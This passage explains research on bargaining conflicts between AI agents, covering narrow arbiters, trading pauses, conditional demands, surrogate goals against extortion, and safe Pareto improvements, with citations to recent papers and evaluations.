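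The parties can also name an arbiter when they sign, as some blockchain users do by giving a third person a key. For an option, the arbiter's powers must be narrow. If the arbiter could lower the price whenever 15 seemed too high, the buyer would ask for a reduction every time, and the seller would again have no reason to adapt the unit. The arbiter could safely decide whether an event listed in the contract, such as a flood, had happened. This safeguard does not help against an extortionist, who will not agree to an arbiter.

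Regulators could impose a pause on everyone. Hammond and colleagues suggest one for groups of agents whose behaviour passes set thresholds, and cite the crash of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and a halt in trading interrupted the fall. A compulsory delay before any commitment took effect would let two agents that had both demanded 9 see the clash before they were bound, but each might still wait for the other to withdraw.

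Agents that can read each other's code can make their demands conditional. One might demand 5 if the other has also locked in a demand, and 9 otherwise. Two such agents would get 5 each. Against an agent that demands 9 whatever happens, the conditional agent must either give in, which rewards the other's stubbornness, or stand firm and get nothing.

Safe Pareto improvements are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever strategies the parties would otherwise have used. The idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named in a 2017 blog post, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.

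Suppose the hospital's agent is designed to mind losing a worthless digital token exactly as much as losing the hospital's patient records. If the token is slightly easier to destroy, the gang will threaten the token instead. The agent gives in as often as before, so the gang is no worse off and the hospital pays just as often. But when the agent refuses, the gang destroys the token and the records survive. The scheme fails if the gang doubts that the agent cares about the token.

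Making a clash less harmful can also leave both agents worse off. Suppose two agents that both demand 9 got 1.5 each instead of nothing. A clash would then be better than giving in, which brings 1, so both would always lock in 9. Each would get 1.5, less than the 1.8 they averaged when a clash brought nothing. A safe improvement therefore has to leave the parties' demands unchanged, and researchers have not settled how to guarantee that.

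Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study improvements based on promises that others can check afterwards from how the game was played, such as a promise not to use a certain move. In some of the settings they examine, it is computationally hard even to determine whether an improvement exists. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, explains how to test whether current models reason in ways that would rule out such improvements. The paper is a guide to running the tests, and it leaves open how often today's models make this mistake.
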